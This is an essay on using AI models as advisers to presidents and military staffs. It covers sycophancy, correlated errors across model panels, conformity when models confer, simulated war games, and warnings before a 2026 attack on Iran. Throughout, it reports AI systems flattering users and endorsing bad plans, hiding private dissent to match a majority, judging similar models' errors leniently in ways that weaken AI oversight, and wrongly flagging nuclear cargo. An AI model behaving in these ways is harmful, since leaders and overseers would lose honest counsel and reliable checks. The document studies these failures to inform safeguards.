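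The evidence is thinnest for the most recent systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's flagship model in September, describes the company's tests of whether the model behaves as intended. A revision six days later added that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings. There is no known independent test of Astra for sycophancy, so a government that adopted it as an adviser would have to run its own.

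Researchers are also trying to train models to resist pressure while still responding to evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts, including rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the material provided and being factually correct. Their method reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried, and by up to 17 points on a kind of pressure the training did not include.

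The separation matters because a stubborn adviser is also dangerous. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) is named for this problem. Suppose an AI has told the president that a neighbouring army is only conducting an exercise, and an officer then enters a new report of ammunition moving to the front. The AI should change its estimate because of the report, and by the same amount whether a general or a junior analyst enters it. If it treats every challenge as pressure, it will keep its first answer even as evidence against that answer accumulates.

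### Sycophancy in military planning

Military staffs face a version of this problem every day because they use AI to choose targets and compare plans. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophancy would harm them in the short term by strengthening commanders' existing biases. Over a longer period, it would lead the organisation to trust the system too much, because a machine that keeps confirming good officers' judgements appears reliable. This would encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs.

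Kwik's argument is theoretical, and later experiments support some parts of it better than others. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots and found that the effect on existing biases depends on how one-sided the system is. Overtrust looks like the more serious danger. Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic AI more. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot reduced people's errors less than the ordinary one did, but made them more certain of their choices. Both experiments measured people after short conversations, so they cannot show how two years of daily use would affect a headquarters.

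Kwik expects that developers will never remove sycophancy completely by changing the model, so he wants armed forces to train users to recognise it and to adopt procedures that limit the damage. Training may be hard to get right if people can't tell a sycophantic AI from a neutral one, as Cheng's participants could not. Procedures look more promising, because nobody has to detect a bias to keep the commander's preference out of the prompt.

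A headquarters could also measure how often its own system endorses plans. It would collect plans from past exercises, including some that had clearly failed, and submit each one as the commander's favourite. Twenty failed plans would be enough to distinguish an adviser that endorses 70 per cent of bad plans from one that endorses 20 per cent. The exercises would have to be unpublished, because a model could easily object to a plan whose failure is described in its training data, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

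## Would several AI advisers disagree with one another?

A government that does not want to depend on one AI adviser could buy several from different companies and compare their answers. This would be a kind of multiple advocacy, with models in place of departments, and one model might object even if the others gave the answer the president wanted. But it works only if the models make different mistakes. If five models misread the evidence in the same way, the president gets the same wrong answer five times and may take the repetition for confirmation.

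Models from rival companies are likely to resemble one another for several reasons. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so a false belief common in that text can end up in all of them. Developers also use similar methods to tune their models toward answers that similar raters like, and some of the training text may come from other companies' models. Models that can read one another's answers may also follow the majority.

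### How many opinions a panel contains

The overlap between advisers can be expressed as the correlation of their errors, ρ. It is 0 if one adviser's mistake on a question tells us nothing about whether another is also wrong, and 1 if they always go wrong on the same questions. If *n* advisers all have the same correlation with one another, the effective number of independent advisers is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

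The formula comes from the way averaging reduces error. If one adviser's error has variance σ², the average error of *n* independent advisers has variance σ²/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, because each adviser's errors overlap with those of the *n* − 1 others. Setting the result equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally reliable. For five advisers with a correlation of 0.6, this is

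5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

Adding more AI advisers hardly increases the number of independent opinions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, derives a ceiling of 1/ρ on the effective number of independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between them. That ceiling is about 1.7 here, so even a hundred such advisers would count as fewer than two independent ones.

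Correlation between advisers' errors is most harmful when all the advisers agree. Suppose each of the five advisers answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The right-hand column assumes a simple pattern that produces a correlation of 0.6, in which all five give the same answer, right or wrong, on 60 per cent of questions and answer independently on the rest.

| | Independent advisers | Correlation of 0.6 |
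|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 12% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 16% |

When these correlated advisers agree, they are wrong about one time in six, compared with about one time in a thousand when five independent advisers agree.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, while the best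 single model was right on 71.8 per cent. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94 per cent.

Results were similar on two other sets of sentences and on a test of choosing the better of two answers, with effective numbers between 2.0 and 2.5. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

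These tasks are very different from judging whether an army is about to attack, and people disagreed on many of the items. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models provided about 1.6 independent evaluations. This estimate used the correlation of the models' answers rather than of their errors, so some of the overlap may come from models agreeing because they were right.

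Disagreement within a panel can still be a useful warning. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63 per cent of the time. A president could take a split panel as a sign that a question needs more work, though unanimity would not be enough reason to stop asking questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at which wrong answers models choose. On a set of 14,042 questions with four options each, they compared 71 models in pairs. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. (The 60 per cent is not a ρ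 of 0.6, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question in the first place.)

Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong options than others. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is harder to explain in this way. Having the same developer made less difference than one might expect, raising agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second after adjusting for accuracy.

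Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Good models often agree just because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91 per cent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' measure, CAPA, refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking account of the probability each model gave to each option.

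They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands, and this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern. Kim and colleagues had used the same public leaderboard for one of their datasets, so the two papers only partly confirm each other. Both papers also studied models that are now old, and the trend may not have continued in newer ones.

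Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A president's staff might ask a second model to check the first one's memorandum. If the two models share a blind spot, the second is likely to approve the first one's error.

### Do they think of the same options?

Many questions in a crisis have no single right answer, and an adviser may be most useful for proposing something nobody has considered. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meanings and found that the average similarity between answers from two different models was between 71 and 82 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese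 company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this scale. When they took pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas, the typical similarity was still 70 to 72 per cent. This makes the original figures much less striking, but very similar pairs, those above 80 per cent, were still two to three times as common in the original data as among the pairs with different ideas. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would have been.

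Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in about 80 per cent of the answers. The other metaphors included a glacier, a pickpocket and a candle, and most of the unusual ones came from answers that offered several metaphors. The researchers found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. If models' strategic advice is as similar as their metaphors, a president who asks five of them for their best option may get five versions of one plan. The president would do better to ask each model for half a dozen options and read all of them.

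### What happens when the advisers confer

The panel's range of opinions can narrow further if its members read one another's answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced a set of tests for this kind of conformity, in which a model may abandon a correct judgement because other models disagree. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models, each with seven peers. When all seven peers gave the same wrong answer, small models adopted it 27.8 per cent of the time, medium-sized ones 10.4 per cent and large ones 7.1 per cent.

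The experiment then added allies, peers who rejected the majority's answer. With three allies, the large models conformed only 1.3 per cent of the time. The smaller models hardly changed until the allies nearly outnumbered the others. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiments on people, a single ally removed most of the conformity. One dissenting AI may therefore do less to help other AIs resist a majority than a dissenting minister does to help his colleagues, at least if the other AIs are small models.

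A model that switches to the group's answer may still hold the information behind its first one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that required an intermediate fact, such as which country a city is in when the question asks for its currency. The researchers examined the models' internal activity as they repeated a unanimous wrong answer, and often found the original intermediate fact still there. Unanimity among models can therefore overstate their agreement, much as it did in Leana's groups of people. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, switched to the group's answer on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89 per cent when the researchers hid it. This suggests recording each adviser's answer before the discussion and keeping it in front of that adviser throughout.

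Discussion can also make a group of models more accurate. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tried to explain why some earlier studies found that debate between models beat a simple vote while others found no benefit. Their theory uses three rates:

- *c* is how often a model that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
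- *a* is how often a model that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- γ is how much more often models that see dissent change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Suppose that nearly everyone starts out wrong. Dissent that models voice wins others over at a rate of (1 − *c*)γ, while conformity removes correct opinions at a rate of *ca*. The correct minority grows only if the first quantity is larger, which means that

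*c* < γ / (γ + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. Discussion can help a group recover from a wrong majority if its members hide their disagreement less than about 55 per cent of the time, but not if they hide it more often.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine models on hidden-profile problems, forming each team from copies of one model. They compared what each copy told the group with what it answered when asked separately and promised that nobody would see the reply. The models hid more dissent when told to value cohesion and less when told to be honest. As the theory predicts, teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. The pattern also appeared on two of three other sets of problems but was unclear on the third.

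Models that reasoned at length before answering hid less dissent, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for the option they already favoured. Models gained more from discussion when their reasoning was turned off. The most sophisticated system may therefore not be the best one for a government to buy, though the test was narrow. In each round, a model could post only a recommendation and at most one clue, and could not argue its case in ordinary language.

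Discussion is most promising when one adviser has decisive evidence and states it, and the others are willing to change their answers. But *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that a group could lose its entire advantage when a single model switched to a worse answer held by the majority.

Variety among the models can also help. Mansuri and colleagues list a round table of different models, by Justin Chen and others (2024), among the results that favour debate. Kohli cites a study by Pat Verga and others (2024) in which panels of small, varied models judged answers better than a single large model on six datasets. Kohli reconciles this with the finding on the nine judges by noting that a panel easily beats its average member but may not beat its best one. A varied panel is a good choice for a government that cannot tell in advance which model will be best, as is usual in a new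 crisis.

### Simulated advisers in a crisis

A simpler way to create a panel is to tell one model to play all the advisers, as in Berkoff's idea of adding simulated members to a small group. An experiment in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) suggests why this may fail. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts for a war game about a clash between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The experts formed 48 teams that advised the US president on how to respond. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams of six playing the same game, with one model writing each team's whole conversation.

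The simulated teams often chose the same actions as the experts. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10, and GPT-4o chose 9. But the discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". Simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed, and seldom responded to one another except to agree. Telling them to argue more did not change this. In another test, the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant difference in the teams' decisions.

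Longer simulated conversations still led to more aggressive choices and fewer passive ones, although the players hardly argued. A president who read such a transcript would see six named advisers agree, with no sign that the conversation's length had influenced the result. The models are old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to produce better discussions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had already improved on GPT-3.5.

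Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used much newer models and had each one make decisions separately. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1, chose actions for governments and other organisations in four simulations: the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed quite often, and more in the second round than in the first. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because a model can choose differently when asked the same question again.

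The reasons the models gave were much more alike. Avoiding escalation and preserving stability was the main theme in about a third of each model's explanations, and all six models leaned toward cooperation. They rarely reasoned in terms of rivalry or the balance of power. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into themes and people checked a sample, but the sorting could still have blurred some differences. A president with these six advisers might hear several recommendations but only one theory of how states behave. That would be a serious weakness if their job were to offer a different interpretation of a hostile government.

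The models' actions did not always match their cautious language. All six chose more severe measures in the second round than in the first, as did the students who played the same simulations.

*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found larger differences between models. It tested them on 400 scenarios with more than 60,000 questions and answers written by scholars of international relations. Some widely used models recommended escalation markedly more often than others. But all the models recommended it more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

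So changing the supplier could make an AI adviser more or less hawkish without removing the difference in how it treats the two sides. Models from different suppliers could also disagree merely because their training left them with different general leanings. If one recommended a strike and another a protest for that reason, the president would learn little about the crisis from their disagreement. He would learn more by finding out which fact would change each model's advice.

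AI advisers can also all omit the same option. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. A model that won't give way as a leader might still list a concession if asked for options as an adviser. But if the reluctance carried over, a panel of AIs advising Kennedy would have added to the majority against trading the Jupiter missiles, which was an accommodation.

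### How to choose and test a panel

Buying from several developers produces some disagreement, but much less than a government might expect from the number of contracts. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and at 0.39 between models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made by Anthropic and Google. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.9.

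A government could measure the overlap before it signs the contracts. It would need questions from past crises whose answers are now known, preferably from classified files that no developer has used for training. Each model would answer every question separately, using the same documents. Officials would then mark the errors, calculate the correlation for each pair of models, and put the average into the formula. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions, so the test is practical. Kohli also suggests treating a panel's results with caution if its effective number of members is less than half the actual number, and the nine judges were far below that threshold.

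A less accurate model is sometimes a better addition to a panel than the most accurate one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes a way to choose models that accounts for how their errors overlap. Suppose a ministry already uses adviser A, which gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and is considering B or C as a second opinion.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it gets wrong | 15 | 25 |
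| Questions that both it and A get wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Errors by A that it would catch | 8 | 15 |
| False alarms, where A was right | 3 | 20 |
| Correlation of its errors with A's | 0.63 | 0 |
| Effective number of advisers, including A | 1.2 | 2 |

B is more accurate, but C would catch almost twice as many of A's errors. However, C would be right in only 15 of its 35 disagreements with A, while B would be right in eight of its 11. C is the better choice if a missed error could start a war and analysts have time to investigate each disagreement. If they have only an hour, as Nixon's advisers did in 1973, B may be more useful.

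Recommendations are harder to score than factual judgements, because even afterwards nobody can be sure which policy would have worked best. The ministry could instead count how many distinct options the panel proposes. Officials who do not know who wrote each paper would group those that recommend essentially the same thing for the same reasons. They should do this for five models asked once each, one model asked five times, and five human advisers. If the five models produce no more distinct options than the single model, the other four contracts have added very little.

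Comparing models cannot reveal a leaning that they all share. To find one, the ministry could give each model the same crisis twice with the countries' names swapped, so that Russia's ships are in the American position and vice versa. If every model recommends restraint to one country and escalation to the other on the same facts, adding another model from the same market is unlikely to help. The ministry would need people on the panel who do not share the leaning.

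## Would leaders heed an AI's dissent, and who could silence it?

A government could run all these tests, buy a panel of models that disagree with one another, and still gain nothing from their objections. The leader might hear an objection and go ahead anyway. Officials might trust the AI so much that they stop checking its advice. Or someone might change the AI's instructions so that it no longer objects. Each failure needs its own remedy, and a more accurate model would not necessarily help with any of them.

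### The warnings before the attack on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Reporters have reconstructed the decision in unusual detail, mostly from anonymous sources. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which draws on reporting for a book about Donald Trump's presidency, describes two meetings in the White House Situation Room. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, told Trump that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks. He expected Iran to be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and thought that bombing and renewed street protests could bring down the government. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

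American analysts spent the night assessing Netanyahu's claims. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that expecting a popular uprising and a new secular government was detached from reality. On 12 February John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, gave Trump this assessment and called the plans for regime change "farcical". Marco Rubio agreed in cruder terms. He was national security adviser, the official George wanted as a neutral custodian, but he also ran a department as secretary of state.

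The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for US intelligence agencies, reached a similar conclusion in February. It found that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to produce a new government, even if Iran's leaders died, according to Navy Times (2026). The Times of Israel, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the council finished the assessment about a week before the war and that the White House would not say whether Trump had received it.

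Officials apparently warned Trump about retaliation too. In Landay, Stewart and Banco (2026), *Trump was warned of likely Iranian retaliation on Gulf allies, sources say*, a US official told Reuters that Trump was told before the war that Iran might strike Gulf capitals. Two other people said he was told Iran would probably try to close the strait. Iran did both, and on 16 March Trump told reporters, "Nobody expected that. We were shocked." One of Reuters' sources said the assessments had listed attacks on the Gulf states as possible but not certain.

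Two days later senators questioned the intelligence chiefs in public. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, refused to disclose internal conversations (Tucker, Klepper and Groves 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard won't say whether she warned Trump*). Joe Kent, who had just resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center, held that Iran had posed no imminent threat, and Ratcliffe also disputed that view. A transcript in *Intelligence Officials Tell Senator King* (Office of Senator Angus King 2026) shows King asking three times whether anyone had told the president about the strait. Gabbard answered that the agencies had long expected Iran to use it as leverage and that the Pentagon had planned accordingly. King replied that the Pentagon had said it had no such plan.

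In August the *Wall Street Journal* published a more explicit account, which Güngör (2026) summarises in *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war*. The Journal's sources said Gabbard had told Trump that killing the supreme leader would probably bring a more hard-line successor and lead Iran to close the strait. Vice-President JD Vance had argued for negotiating first. When others worried about munitions shortages, Trump reportedly suggested that the military could "handle any problems" as they arose.

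The evidence that Trump heard the case against regime change is strong but not conclusive. Several news organisations reported it, but some may have relied on the same sources, and officials have good reason to claim foresight once a war goes badly. Reporters described the council's assessment within ten days of the first strikes, before anyone knew how long the war would last, so it is the best evidence of what the agencies thought, though it doesn't prove that the president read it.

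Ignoring a warning is also different from weighing it and deciding to attack. Trump's advisers had told him two of Netanyahu's aims were achievable, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said the war was not aimed at regime change. A president could have accepted the whole assessment and still ordered strikes to weaken Iran's forces. But Trump said he wanted a new government, which his intelligence officials had told him not to expect.

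Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* considers a similar defence, that Trump faced conflicting assessments and made a reasonable judgement that turned out wrong. It rejects this because most of his senior security officials had dismissed regime change without hedging. It calls the problem "permission capture", in which the agencies give a sound warning, but the president prefers whoever makes action sound easy, and his other advisers learn to stop pressing their objections. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the risks without recommending for or against the attack. According to the Irish Times, all the sceptics except Vance deferred to the president's instincts.

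An AI critic would therefore have had little to add about regime change. Trump had reportedly heard the objection in unmistakable terms from Ratcliffe, the head of the CIA. An AI repeating it would have had less standing, and Trump could have dismissed it more easily.

### What AI did in the war, and what it may not have done

American forces used AI heavily to carry out the attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, helped them choose targets and weapons. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused more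 strikes with victory. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the strait.

Some commentators have suggested that a sycophantic AI also encouraged the decision to go to war. In *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, Marcus finds it easy to imagine that senior people at the Pentagon were swayed by flattering answers, but he offers no evidence that they were. The Ukrainian site ITnews goes further in *Війна з Іраном могла початися через "психоз" ШІ* ("The war with Iran may have begun because of AI 'psychosis'"), suggesting that pre-war simulations predicted what planners hoped for, but it calls this a hypothesis and names no simulation. No public document or witness account shows an AI advising Trump on whether to attack, and Netanyahu's presentation and Trump's own optimism are enough to explain the decision.

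### Claude's memorandum

Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict at Tufts University, tried to find out what an AI would have told the president. In *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* (World Peace Foundation), he describes asking Anthropic's Claude, after the war had begun, to write a 2,000-word memorandum as the national security adviser, using only public material from 26 February or earlier. He asked what might happen if the United States joined an Israeli attack that began by killing the supreme leader, and how Iran would retaliate.

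Claude took about four minutes. It predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American and Gulf facilities, and it gave four scenarios:

| Scenario | Claude's probability |
|---|---|
| Iran's government collapses quickly | 10–15% |
| A long regional war | 40–50% |
| A stalemate in which hard-liners consolidate power | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Close to zero |

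The memorandum also warned that Israel and the United States would want different targets and endings, and listed alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage. De Waal checked the sources and found that they all predated the cut-off.

This check cannot rule out hindsight. Suppose that 30 of 100 articles published before the war predicted that Iran would close the strait. If a model's training data or search results include the outcome, it might cite ten of those 30 and none of the other 70, even when instructed to use only old material. Every source would have an acceptable date, but the model would have selected them based on the outcome.

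De Waal also knew how the war had started when he wrote the prompt. He mentioned the killing of the supreme leader, which told Claude which opening move to consider, and he effectively asked for a warning by requesting risks and retaliation. The scenarios are hard to score because a long war and a stalemate under hard-liners can both happen. Claude gave these two a combined probability of at least 75 per cent, so almost any bad outcome would have made the memorandum look right.

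A better test would use a model that finished training before the crisis and has no internet access. Researchers would ask it a neutral question, such as whether the United States should join the attack, several times and seal the answers until the outcome was known. They would also include crises that turned out better than people feared. In June 2025, for example, American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran responded with a limited attack and left the strait open. An AI that had predicted disaster then would have been wrong, and the president might reasonably have trusted it less the next time. That outcome may also help explain why Trump discounted the warnings of 2026.

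Even if Claude had no help from hindsight, its main warnings matched what Trump's own officials had reportedly told him. The experiment is more relevant to a leader without a large intelligence service, who could get a serious list of risks in a few minutes. But it is not evidence that the leader would act on them.

### When officials trust the machine too much

Trump rejected unwelcome advice, but a group can also accept an AI's advice too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the best informed. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to overconfident beginners, who know enough to use a system but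 not enough to recognise its limits. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months might well be such a beginner.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on the same task with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who identified an aircraft, received advice, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Their training may explain the difference, but so may the timing. The cadets took part in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, and in the meantime many people had learned from ChatGPT that an AI can be confidently wrong. Fewer than half the invited cadets completed the survey, and Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

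Soldiers can also trust an algorithm too little. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to reject its recommendations, especially when a strike might kill many civilians. Features that explained the system's reasoning reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more carefully. This suggests that officials will take an AI's dissent more seriously if they can see the reasons for it. But this system recommended action, and the personnel might have responded differently to one that recommended restraint.

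Neither result shows how a cabinet would behave. Identifying an aircraft has a right answer and is work for fairly junior staff, as Horowitz and Kahn point out. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who more closely resemble a president's advisers. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight conditions. But the survey measured attitudes, and people who say they would trust an AI only under strict oversight may still rely on it in a crisis.

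A more accurate AI could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After an AI adviser has been right for two years, leaders will therefore probably check its advice less carefully and may miss a mistake.

An incident from the war with Iran suggests another danger. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells a CNN report based on accounts from four people familiar with the episode. A special operations analyst gave a chatbot classified intercepts and the manifest of a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report, which went out across the military.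 Aircraft were flying and troops were preparing to board the ship when more experienced analysts checked the evidence and found the mistake.

Participants in the experiments knew when their advice came from an algorithm, but the officers who prepared to board the ship apparently had what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. Training them to distrust AI would therefore not have helped. They would have needed a label explaining how the analyst had produced the report and a link to the original manifest. CNN's sources said no single set of rules governed the use of AI across the American military and intelligence agencies. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how these tools affected users' judgement.

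The attack on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab may have been a worse failure of the same kind. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. O'Connor cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, so how much AI contributed is unknown. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths had often come from assumptions nobody challenged, and that an AI that copies existing procedures will make the same errors faster.

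### Would people object less?

Assigning an AI to object could make officials feel that they no longer need to. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the person fell silent, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. An official with a doubt might likewise leave it to the AI to object. No known experiment has tested this with officials. In the one study that put an AI critic in a small hierarchy, juniors typed slightly less when it argued on its own, but there were too few groups to show whether the difference was real.

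The possible loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that an official who knows of a fatal flaw has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it, and that an AI has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that the leader hears of the flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 65%

If the AI's presence halves the official's chance of speaking, the figure is

1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.3) = 47.5%

The leader is then slightly worse off than without the AI. In this example, adding the AI helps only if the official's chance of speaking stays above about 29 per cent. If the flaw is not in any document, as with Allen Dulles's unwritten hopes in 1961, the AI cannot find it, and any fall in human objections leaves the leader worse off.

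As a simple remedy, each official could write down his main objection before seeing the AI's, and the chairman could read out all of them. This would also protect the officials from deferring to the AI, because they would already have committed themselves on paper.

### Leaders with their own chatbots

A leader can also consult an AI alone. Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite, which is roughly what Janis wanted from a devil's advocate. His spokesman said Kristersson did not share sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT and warned that relying on it for simple things could lead to overconfidence.

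In March 2023, Romanian Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced an AI system called Ion as an honorary adviser. Ion was supposed to gather citizens' opinions from social media and report them to the government. Its task did not include reporting the views of officials who knew about a particular plan.

These examples do not show that either leader changed a decision because of an AI, and they involve ordinary government more than war. Kristersson's habit could help in a crisis if he kept asking for the opposite view, but a public chatbot without access to secret documents could criticise only the general idea of a plan. If a leader asks in private for reasons to go ahead, nobody else will know how he put the question or how many times he asked it unless the records are released. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle,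 then Britain's technology secretary.

### Whose instructions come first?

The companies that make these systems publish rules on candour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the company's models to avoid sycophancy, to push back politely when a request seems to conflict with the user's interests, and then to respect the user's decision. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while accepting that the decision belongs to someone else. These rules state what the companies intend, and OpenAI's did not prevent the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users.

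Both documents also rank the people who give instructions. Broadly, the company's rules come first, then those of the organisation that builds a service on the model, then those of the person typing. In a government, the office that sets up the system would rank second and the president, as a user, would rank third. If the Pentagon's standing instructions limited the system to military options, it would normally follow them even if the president asked about diplomacy.

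Under Anthropic's constitution, a deploying organisation may restrict what Claude does but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests, and Claude should tell users when it cannot help with something. The president would therefore at least learn that a restriction existed. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A government that buys a custom system would have to ask which rules apply.

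American defence policy gives the Pentagon more control over these limits. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth aimed to give about three million staff access to advanced models at every classification level. He told the department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and to write contracts that permit any lawful use. A requirement to be truthful should protect an AI that reports bad news, but the department decides what counts as objective, and an official who dislikes an objection could call it ideological.

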